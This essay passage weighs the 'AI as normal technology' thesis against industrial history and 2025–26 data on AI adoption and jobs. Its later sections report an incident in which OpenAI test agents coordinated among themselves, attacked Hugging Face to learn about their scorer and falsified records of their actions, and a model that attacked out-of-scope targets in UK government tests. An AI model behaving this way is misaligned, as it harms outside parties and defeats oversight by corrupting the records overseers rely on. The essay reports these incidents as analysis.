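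They also argue that electricity strengthened armed forces indirectly, by making factories more productive. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were producing 30,000 a year. The first figure counts existing aircraft and the second counts annual production, so they aren't directly comparable, and the government's willingness to pay for aircraft must explain much of the increase. Cheap power made mass production easier, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the increase.

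Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology favours countries with a strong civilian industry in it. Other scholars had predicted the opposite, reasoning that commercial technology is cheap and spreads easily, so weaker states should catch up. Ding and Dafoe cite Russia as evidence against this. Its navy was the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat, in 1904, and its army trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical firms and few skilled workers, and it imported essential components. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. Russian operators sent marching orders by radio without proper encryption, and the Germans read them and went on to capture about 100,000 men.

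To test whether Russia was simply poor or badly run, Ding and Dafoe compare its record in submarines, which needed a narrower range of skills and had few civilian uses. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, so general backwardness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Russian submarines depended on German engines and suffered when the war cut off the supply. Tannenberg is also only one battle, and within weeks the same Russian army, with much the same equipment, had beaten Austria-Hungary in Galicia.

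Ding later applied the idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the states that rose were those that spread a general-purpose technology most widely, even if others invented more or led the most glamorous industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead in chemistry, but the United States trained more mechanics and engineers, used machine tools across many industries, and became the leading economy.

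This research gives Narayanan and Kapoor considerable support. Invention mattered less than use, which took decades and depended on training, habits and organization. Ding and Dafoe even suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not come until about the 2050s, though they note that AI differs from electricity in important ways and that the delays may be getting shorter. Yet the research supports the industrial revolution objection equally. Slow, uneven diffusion gave everyone time to adapt, but it also let states with a broad industrial base keep their lead for a long time, and states without one could not catch up quickly by spending money.

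### Whether industry made war deadlier

People who make the objection often add that wars became far worse after industrialization. Absolute death tolls support this claim, since the Second World War killed some 60 to 80 million people, more than any earlier war. But the world's population was also much larger by then, and the comparison is less clear for deaths as a share of population.

The Thirty Years' War (1618–48) is the usual counterexample. The Holy Roman Empire lost an estimated 15 percent to a third of its population, mostly to hunger and disease. The Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–64) killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people, or about 5 to 7 percent of a population of a little over 400 million. The government's side got steamers and modern rifles late in that war, but most of the fighting was not industrial, and famine and disease again caused many of the deaths. By comparison,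 the First World War killed about 1 percent of the world's population and the Second about 3 percent.

Those percentages mix a region, a country and the whole world, which makes the modern wars look less deadly than they were. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people out of roughly 195 million between 1941 and 1945, or 14 percent. That is a smaller share than many estimates for the Thirty Years' War, but it took four years instead of thirty. If the Holy Roman Empire lost a fifth of its people, its losses averaged about 0.7 percent a year, compared with 3.5 percent for the Soviet Union. Industry seems to have let large states destroy each other's populations much faster. Railways and factories could keep millions of men fighting through the winter, when an army in 1630 would have run out of food.

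Killing people quickly on a large scale did not always require industry either. In Rwanda in 1994, attackers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, in a country of some seven million, largely with machetes, clubs and small arms. Governments' aims and their ability to organize people matter at least as much as their equipment.

Statistical studies have not settled the question. Aaron Clauset (2018) analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that their sizes and timing were consistent with an unchanging process. The relative peace since 1945 would have to last another century or more before he could count it as a real trend. This weakens the case that war is dying out, but it doesn't show that industry made war worse, because the data begin after industrialization had begun. For earlier centuries, historians have mainly rough estimates of the dead,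 often from the parish or tax records of places that war had wrecked.

Industrial technology plausibly made killing in war faster and larger in scale, but it is unproven that it raised the share of people who die in war. Nuclear weapons made it possible to kill much of a country's population in a day, and nobody can estimate the risk they pose from the number of people wars have killed so far.

### The military exception

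Very little of this history contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, because they leave out military AI. They state this exclusion as a caveat in their discussion of arms races, where they say they worry less about races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy applications without enough oversight. For two computer scientists, acknowledging this limit was much better than writing confidently about war.

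Alexander, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, appreciates the honesty but thinks the omission is too serious. He argues that armed forces are central to arms races, so playing down arms races without discussing armed forces does not address the worry. He also doubts that anyone can keep the civilian and military sectors apart. OpenAI and Google, rather than defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, make the most advanced American systems. A government that wants those systems for its military will therefore hesitate to restrain those companies, even when restraint would make sense for civilian reasons. He suspects that when opponents of regulation say America has to compete with China, much of the competition they have in mind is military.

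Sullivan (2026), a lawyer who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, accepts in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that AI may be normal in business, where companies that adopt it too quickly risk lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity. He argues that these pressures are weak or missing in war, because commanders worry more about falling behind an enemy than about a faulty product, taxpayers and civilians on the battlefield bear most of the consequences of mistakes, and secrecy keeps outsiders from finding out about them. If he is right, evidence that AI spreads slowly in civilian life does not apply to armies.

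The history of electricity gives some reason to doubt that militaries always adopt technology quickly. The American navy had the incentives Sullivan describes, but its officers' pride slowed its adoption of radio for fifteen years. Completing the adoption then took a world war and orders from Congress and the president. Militaries can probably be slow in peacetime and very fast once they are losing men. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are competing over which of them can adopt AI successfully, and that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the American defence budget. His view is close to Ding and Dafoe's, and it implies that how each country organizes its forces matters more than how much it spends.

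The balance of power would be part of the essay's subject even if military and civilian AI could be kept completely separate. Ding and Dafoe found that armed forces draw their strength from civilian industry, and for most of the nineteenth century Britain's rivals had more to fear from its shipyards and ironworks than from any secret weapon. If AI raises productivity over several decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and some countries use it much better than others, their relative power will change even without autonomous weapons. That change would result from the slow civilian diffusion that the essay does cover.

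The exclusion therefore limits how much the thesis can reassure people. The essay argues that change will be gradual, which may comfort someone worried about losing an office job, but it does not forecast whether there will be a war over Taiwan or whether some countries will fall far behind their neighbours.

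## Whether slow spread gives institutions time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor's calm about AI in civilian life depends a good deal on institutions having time to respond. But change that is slow on average can still be fast for the people it affects, and time helps only if somebody with power wants to act. British industrial history gives reason to worry about both problems.

### Why electric motors paid off late

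*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used the slow spread of electricity to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. In 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors took roughly another two decades to supply half the power that drove factory machinery. According to Devine (1983), they supplied more than three quarters of it in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

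Much of the delay came from old factories that still worked. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that it did not pay to scrap a serviceable plant built for steam or water power, so owners added electric motors to it. In this "group drive" system, one motor turned a shaft that ran a cluster of machines. The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor and could be placed where the work required. Owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest. These changes were easiest to make in new factories, which firms built in large numbers only in the 1920s, when investment conditions were good.

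Other things had to change too. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional utilities replaced the generators in individual plants. The utilities could expand partly because they had escaped regulation by town governments. The end of mass immigration from Europe also made labour expensive. Industrial wages, relative to prices in general, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier.

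For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1 percent a year relative to the capital and labour used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year on the same measure, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a capability can exist for a generation before it does much for the economy. It gives less reason to think that governments would use that time to prepare. An official who studied electric motors in 1915 would have had thirty years of evidence that they hardly mattered, just before their largest effects arrived within a single decade. The 1920s were good years for many American factory workers, so this is not a precedent for disaster. But if a harmful change followed the same curve, most of the time available to prepare would pass before governments had much reason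 to act.

AI may not take 45 years to spread, because a firm can subscribe to a chatbot without waiting for a building to wear out. The firm may still need years to reorganize its work around the chatbot.

### How fast jobs can change before people lose them

Suppose a new technology changes 30 percent of jobs so much that the people who do them need to be replaced or retrained. If the change takes 60 years, it affects 0.5 percent of all jobs a year. If careers last 40 to 50 years, 2 to 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, four or five times as many, so in principle retirement alone could absorb the change. If the same change takes ten years, it affects 3 percent of jobs a year, which is more than retirement could absorb. The two rates are equal when the change takes 12 years if careers last 40 years (30 ÷ 2.5), or 15 years if they last 50 (30 ÷ 2).

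This comparison overstates how much retirements help, because it counts them across the whole economy. A retiring nurse leaves a vacancy, but a redundant translator can't fill it without years of training. If workers can't switch trades at all, only retirements within the shrinking trades help.

If those trades stop recruiting, their workers are evenly spread in age, and everyone works for 40 years, one fortieth of the original workers retire each year. The trades can then disappear without forcing anyone out only if they take at least 40 years to do it. If they disappear in 20 years, half their workers, or 15 percent of the country's workforce, have to leave early. If they disappear in ten, three quarters do, or 22.5 percent of the workforce.

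How slowly a technology must spread for workers to adapt depends on how easily they can change jobs. 12 to 15 years is enough if everyone can switch, but it takes 40 to 50 if nobody can. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of "decades" covers nearly all of that range, so a 35-year-old translator can't use it to judge whether to worry.

### The handloom weavers

The power loom spread slowly, in the way Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Edmund Cartwright patented it in 1785, but early versions worked badly and manufacturers were slow to adopt them. By the usual estimates, Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,000 in 1820, 100,000 in 1833 and 250,000 in 1850.

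The number of cotton handloom weavers grew until the 1820s, when it reached about 240,000. According to George Henry Wood's 1910 history of cotton wages, which later historians have relied on heavily, the number was about the same in 1830 but had fallen to around 43,000 by 1850. Britain's workforce in 1831 was about seven million, so the trade lost roughly 0.14 percent of the country's jobs each year, which would have looked gradual in the national figures. But the number of weavers fell by about 8 percent a year, more than three times as fast as people normally retire.

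The handloom weavers' pay collapsed even earlier. Wood's figures put average earnings at about 23 shillings a week in 1805, 8 shillings in 1820 and 6 in 1830. Falling prices after 1815 offset a little of the loss. With only 14,000 power looms at work in 1820, machines can't have taken most of the weavers' work by then. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and soldiers home from the Napoleonic Wars, Irish migrants and farm workers crowded into it. The power loom then kept pay from ever recovering.

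Retirement can shrink a trade painlessly only if new workers stay away, and people kept entering this one for two decades after wages began to fall. Many had no better choice, and others could not have known in 1810 that a machine with so few users would eventually take over.

Parliament had plenty of time to help the weavers. In 1808 it rejected a minimum wage for them, and in 1813 it repealed an old law that let magistrates fix wages. A parliamentary committee sided with the weavers in the 1830s, but the Commons refused to act on its advice. In 1841, 56 years after Cartwright patented his power loom, a royal commission concluded that weavers should leave the trade and keep their children out of it. Economists argued that a legal minimum would only have put weavers out of work sooner, and they may have been right. But Parliament did not pay for retraining or compensation, and in 1834 it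 made poor relief harsher.

### From known harm to working law

Parliament eventually dealt with some of the other harms of industry. In 1784, after an outbreak of fever at a cotton mill in Radcliffe, near Manchester, local magistrates asked a group of physicians led by Thomas Percival to investigate. The physicians objected to night work and long hours, especially for children. Parliament limited the hours of pauper apprentices in 1802 and barred children under nine from cotton mills in 1819, but it relied on local magistrates to enforce both laws, which many mill owners ignored.

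The Factory Act of 1833 worked better because it created paid inspectors, though only four for the whole country. It banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, and limited those under 13 to nine hours a day and those under 18 to twelve. The act came 49 years after the physicians' report, too late to protect the children who worked at Radcliffe in 1784.

Campaigners pressured the government into acting. Workers organized committees for shorter hours, Richard Oastler compared the Yorkshire mills to slavery in a newspaper letter of 1830, and in 1832 former mill children told a parliamentary committee about beatings and injuries. The government responded by protecting children but did not limit men's hours.

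Between 1835 and 1838 the share of cotton-mill workers who were under 13 fell from about 13 percent to about 5. Some of that fall was probably not real, since England had no civil registration of births until 1837 and surgeons had to judge a child's age by appearance. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that child labour was already declining and that the law only sped up the decline. The inspectors' reports had a more lasting effect, because they gave Parliament evidence for stronger laws in 1844 and 1847.

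Public health took about as long. Cholera killed roughly 30,000 people in Britain in 1831–32, and in 1842 the civil servant Edwin Chadwick published a report connecting disease with filth and bad drainage. Parliament passed the first Public Health Act six years later, with cholera again spreading across Europe. The law let towns set up boards of health, but a central board could impose one only where more than 23 people in every 1,000 died each year. It did not cover London. Many local taxpayers resented the cost. By the mid-1850s the boards served only about two million of the 18 million people in England and Wales, and in 1858 Parliament let the central board lapse.

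The Public Health Act of 1875, passed 33 years after Chadwick's report, made local authorities everywhere responsible for drainage and a proper water supply. In the meantime, two more cholera epidemics had added to the pressure, and many urban working men had gained the vote in 1867. The death rate in England and Wales fell from about 22 per 1,000 in the early 1870s to under 19 in the early 1890s. Better food may explain part of the fall, and infant mortality did not fall much until after 1900.

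London's sewers came about differently. Chadwick and many of his contemporaries believed that bad smells caused disease, so in the late 1840s officials had the city's cesspools flushed into the Thames, from which several companies drew drinking water. This probably made the cholera of 1848–49 worse. In the hot summer of 1858 the river's stench became unbearable inside Parliament, and within a few weeks members passed a law to fund new sewers. Joseph Bazalgette's system opened in 1865. When cholera returned the next year, it killed more than 5,000 Londoners, mostly in the East End, where the new sewers were not yet finished. London has not had a major cholera epidemic since.

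In all these cases the delay depended mainly on who was suffering and whether they could make trouble for Parliament. Legislators took half a century to protect mill children, but they acted within weeks when the stench of the Thames reached them. Slower industrialization would have given them more time, but they would have gone on ignoring the problem.

Modern governments are much better placed to adapt than those of the industrial revolution. They have inspectors, health statistics and voters of every class, and they can act quickly. After automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" in American share prices in May 2010, regulators approved new automatic halts to trading within about five weeks. But in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where regulators have been slow. When a car or aircraft fails, people can usually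 tell what caused the harm and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about what the harm from social media is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They also admit that slow regulation is a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now.

### What resilience would involve

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to this problem is resilience. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology. Before anything goes wrong, a government can analyse the risks or take precautions. Afterwards, it can hold people liable or rely on resilience, which is society's capacity to cope. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks of AI are too hard to establish in advance for the first two to work well. They think liability is better, but the cause of a harm is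 often hard to prove. That leaves resilience, most of which has to be built before the harm occurs.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort policy measures by how much their value depends on AI being normal. Protecting the free press and fair labour markets would help in any future, as would technical expertise in government, research on risks, early warning systems, compulsory accident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Other measures would help only if AI is normal, such as releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to adopt them cautiously and be ready to change course.

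That last condition is difficult to meet, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A government could stop further releases but could not undo earlier ones.

The opposite policy is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. Its rationale is that if a superintelligence might escape control, a few companies are easier to watch than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal, this policy makes its actual dangers worse. When most products depend on a few models, a flaw in one exposes them all, just as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. People who defend hospitals and power grids lose access to good tools, and fewer outsiders can study the models for faults. The remaining companies also gain power, which worsens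 the inequality that Narayanan and Kapoor already expect from a normal technology.

Enforcement would also become steadily more intrusive. In their later Knight Institute essay, they point out that nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, while the methods for building AI are widely known. They think open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A policy that gives governments a few more months is useful only if they use that time to prepare.

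Chadwick's cesspools are a fair illustration of their argument. He acted boldly on a mistaken theory and probably killed people. But Bazalgette's backers largely shared that theory, and their equally drastic project saved a great many lives. Governments often have to act before they fully understand a danger, and the history of the Thames shows that they should then check the results.

### Harms that allow no second attempt

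Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, doubts that spreading AI more widely makes a society better at responding to shocks. He implies that a government trying to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks than thousands of cryptocurrencies. He adds that hardly anyone wants to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. Most proposals would regulate those companies or create treaties between states, so they involve less of a trade-off than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

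That is a good reply to the argument about open models. It is weaker on concentration, because expensive rules for large companies can also keep smaller ones out of the market.

Alexander's more serious complaint is that Narayanan and Kapoor expect "plenty of chances to learn from our mistakes", while the largest risk may allow only one. British factory law developed through mistakes. Parliament tried to regulate factories in 1802 and 1819, passed a workable law in 1833, and improved it in 1844 and 1847. It could keep revising the law because the harm, though terrible, was spread over many years and left the country able to try again.

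Garment factories and steamboats, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as successes, followed the same course. They list both among the industries where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them. New York rewrote its factory laws after the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911 killed 146 people. Steamboats reached the Mississippi in 1811–12, and their boilers killed passengers for decades before Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852. Governments can fix such problems, but usually after many people have died.

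The industrial revolution is no guide to a harm that kills millions of people at once, such as an engineered pandemic, or one that leaves nobody able to correct it. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor want defences built beforehand, so that they aren't relying on trial and error. For AI that turns against its operators, they rely partly on early failures. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might break traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with more. This works for clumsy systems but fails if a system can behave well in small tests and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem that better detection can manage. Alexander, who expects such safeguards to fail against much cleverer systems, adds that AI does not help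 the defenders if it is misaligned too.

People who agree with Alexander about the danger can still support resilience. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct because AI is abnormal. If adversaries are gaining dangerous capabilities quickly, slowing down the defenders would be a mistake.

### What both camps asked for in November 2025

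Alexander described Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75 percent allies, and the two camps set out their shared views in a joint statement in Asterisk. Both say that today's AI should not independently control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want the law to make the leading developers disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to examine systems regularly during training and again at the end. They also want stronger legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They say governments should employ enough experts to follow the technology, test models that affect national security, and coordinate defences that AI companies cannot put in place themselves.

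They also agree that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its weaknesses by using it, and that governments should watch for an "intelligence explosion" in which a company secretly uses AI to improve AI very rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, but they signed anyway because rapid progress in secret would be dangerous on either view.

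Most of these proposals are about gathering information. The factory inspectors of 1833 did this too, and it mattered because it is hard to ignore a problem that officials report on every few months. But the inspectors could also take mill owners to court, whereas the statement contains little about what should happen when an auditor finds something alarming. The two camps would probably disagree about that.

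Agreement between rivals has not been enough to produce laws. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action in the United States even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers. They blame increasingly elaborate procedures and the many points at which someone can block a decision in American politics. They also think resilience is harder to organize than a ban, because a president acting alone can restrict a few companies, while resilience requires money from Congress and cooperation among agencies, hospitals, schools and many others.

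### Whether the programme is complacent

Narayanan and Kapoor want new reporting duties, stronger defences for under-protected institutions and a better safety net, so "complacency" is a poor description of their position. They also want governments to compensate people who lose from automation, and to consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they deny that their message is "nothing to see here, move along", and they expect that governments will need to react nimbly to surprises.

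Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's language is more relaxed than their proposals. Narayanan wrote in his World Bank slides, about preparation for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." That is hard to reconcile with what he and Kapoor wrote in 2026 about Washington's failure to act. They may have meant that the technical methods exist, but those methods can't protect a hospital, for example, until somebody pays to install them.

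The programme also has the least detail on displaced workers, whose treatment is the most worrying part of industrial history. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misuse and the control of AI systems at length, but their original essay has only a few sentences on compensation for these workers. They later conceded that they should have been clearer that resilience applies to diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. The weavers needed an income, or help in moving to another trade, before they became destitute. A modern support scheme would have to specify who qualifies, how much they receive and who pays, and start while national employment figures still looked good.

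## What AI's record in 2025 and 2026 shows so far

In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, Thompson noted that the American economy was growing at an average rate and that unemployment was under 5 percent. Radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable, were increasing in number and earning more. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, even translation or customer support. But Britain's national figures would have looked much the same in the 1830s, while hand weaving collapsed. A harmful change is more likely to appear first in particular trades and age groups than in national totals.

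### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the American government asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent had in each survey from December 2025 to early May 2026. By July the figure was 22 percent, up from 18 percent eight months earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Firms had predicted this quite well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper on the winter's results, reports that firms' plans implied 22 percent would be using AI within six months.

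Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. Until then it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about "any business function". Dror Poleg, who charts the results, warns that the resulting jump reflects the new definition. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that, on the old question, the share of firms using AI had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year before growth slowed in spring 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the old question to estimate that AI use, weighted by firms' number of employees, had slipped to 11 percent. A few months later the equivalent figure on the new question was 32 percent, and most of that difference must come from the wording.

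Other surveys give much higher numbers. The Japanese site @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper based on a survey that same winter of executives at about 6,000 companies in four countries. Of the American companies, 78 percent used some form of AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a higher figure still, but that survey covered only graduates of a Goldman Sachs business course, who are hardly typical owners. Just 15 percent of them had fully built AI into their core operations. Surveys of the same country in the same few months can therefore be quoted to argue that AI is spreading fast (78 percent) or slowly (18 percent).

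The Census series is the best guide to pace because it has used the same question and a representative sample since November 2025. If use kept rising by half a percentage point a month, 80 percent of firms would use AI in just under ten years. Technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, with the fastest growth in the middle, and fitting such a curve to 18 and 22 percent gives about seven years. An error of one percentage point in each figure could make that anywhere from five to fifteen years. Any of these would be much faster than the 45 years that electric motors took to supply three quarters of American factory power. But a firm counts as an AI user even if only one employee used it for one task in the past fortnight, whereas a factory that ran on electric motors had already replaced much of its equipment.

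In *Firm Data on AI*, over 90 percent of companies reported that AI had no effect on their employment from 2023 to 2025, and 89 percent reported no effect on productivity. Their executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years and to reduce employment by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries surveyed. The American employees whom the researchers surveyed separately expected AI to add jobs.

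### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of harm is among people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, use records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers, to track employment by age in occupations grouped by how much of the work AI could do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) also compared workers within the same firm, so that one employer's bad year would not look like an effect of AI. It found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, while employment among older workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* reported that the gap for young workers had reached 19 percent by August 2026.

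A gap of 19 percent can arise without 19 percent of the jobs being lost. If employment grew by 10 percent in less exposed occupations and fell by 11 percent in exposed ones, the gap would be 19 percent (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Even if the 19 percent fall consisted entirely of lost jobs, national employment figures would hardly change. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 7 percent of American jobs, and a fifth of those are in the most exposed occupations. The fall would then remove less than 0.3 percent of all jobs (0.07 × 0.2 × 0.19). Over four years that is about 0.07 percent a year, half the rate at which the decline of handloom weaving removed jobs in Britain. Low unemployment is therefore weak evidence against such losses.

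The people affected are different, though. Most of the weavers who suffered were already in the trade, and newcomers kept joining them. American employers now seem to be hiring fewer beginners, which lets an occupation shrink without forcing out its older workers. This hurts graduates who trained for an occupation and cannot get a first job in it.

Remote work may explain part of the gap. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and beginners learn from colleagues who sit near them, so a firm with an empty office has less reason to hire beginners. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023) that software engineers received more comments on their code when they sat near their teammates, and that the effect was largest for young engineers. The timing fits AI better, since remote work took off in 2020 and the gap opened after ChatGPT appeared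 in late 2022. But technology firms hired heavily in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, which could have hidden an earlier effect of remote work.

In 2025 the Stanford team left out occupations that people can do from home and still found the pattern, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still matter a great deal in programming, where nearly every job is exposed to AI and can also be done from home.

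### More code, but not much more software

AI has spread fastest in software, where researchers can also compare how much work people do with how much they finish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

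Narayanan gave Mounk an explanation that fits these numbers closely. He divides cognitive work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and taking responsibility for it. AI mainly speeds up the second part. If that part becomes 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180 percent) and the others don't change, total output rises by about 27 percent (1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.27). Even if AI wrote all code instantly, output would rise by only 50 percent. The close match is partly luck, because the thirds are rough and 180 percent is the top of a range. Narayanan adds that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, though perhaps a little more slowly than before.

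Mounk asked what would stop AI from also taking over the deciding and delivering within three, five or ten years, perhaps at new companies designed around it. If it did, the 50 percent limit would disappear. Current figures can't show whether this will happen, because they come from firms designed for human workers.

AI companies' sales look more dramatic. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts in the first half of 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that the leading companies were earning more than *AI 2027* had predicted, and that revenue is a fairly direct sign of what AI can do in the real world. The blog's author put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion, which he called extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for systems as capable as their benchmark scores imply. Both points are fair, since customers clearly find AI worth paying for, but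 factory owners also bought electric motors for decades before their output rose much.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Survey and payroll figures measure AI as a tool that people use. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human help. In July 2026, a large group of them did something their operator had not wanted.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It meant the agents to work separately, but faults in the test made some of their tasks impossible. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts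 AI models, apparently to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

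OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal prototype that it had never planned to release, and notes that the test lacked its products' safeguards. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the incident the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found from its models. OpenAI first treated it as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

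Narayanan and Kapoor expected badly behaved systems to fail early, while little was at stake, so that their owners could correct or abandon them. The break-in partly fits, since it happened during a test of an unreleased model. But the attack reached an outside company. Operators also learn much less from early failures if they don't notice them, and OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. The attack had ended on the 13th, and Hugging Face had made it public on the 16th.

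The incident also fits badly with the statement both camps signed in November 2025, which describes normal AI as mostly a tool that cannot work alone for long. These agents worked together on a project for about five days, dividing the work and assigning each other tasks. The project was narrow and the setting suited them, so it doesn't show that agents could run a business for a week. But most readers of the statement would not have expected five days of unsupervised cooperation within eight months.

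Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue". They argue that the label draws investigators' attention to the model's behaviour and away from management's decisions about how to design and run the test. By early November those investigators included a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states. On this view the break-in resembles a steamboat boiler explosion in which a company ran dangerous equipment carelessly and harmed outsiders.

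The comparison is useful for deciding who should pay, and it would clearly make the incident a normal industrial accident. It is less useful for deciding how to prevent the next one, because safety inspection has always relied on the fact that a boiler cannot tamper with its own pressure gauge. The agents did the equivalent of tampering, and they didn't need aims of their own to do it, since they were pursuing the passing score that OpenAI had set as their goal.

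Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave her personal view on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* questions how far such incidents support the stronger claim that people will struggle to control more capable systems. They support it to some extent, because a leading company's safeguards failed for days. But the agents never prevented OpenAI from shutting them down, so the case provides little evidence about systems that could prevent a shutdown.

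### Hacking skill and the balance between states

On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level of its internal risk scale. In the 2025 version of the scale, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Only seven months earlier, OpenAI had for the first time treated a model as "High", one level lower. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full hacking abilities.

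A company that tests its own product may be tempted to exaggerate its abilities to impress customers or understate them to avoid regulation. Government tests in Britain give some outside support. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that Astra is better at such attacks and more likely to make them without being asked.

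In principle, this could quickly change the balance of power between states. A state that could find flaws in its rivals' networks faster than they could repair them would have an advantage like the one steamers gave Britain on China's rivers, without needing a larger economy. But a rating describes what a model can do for whoever has access to it. It is not evidence that any government has used Astra this way, or that the advantage would last once others had similar models.

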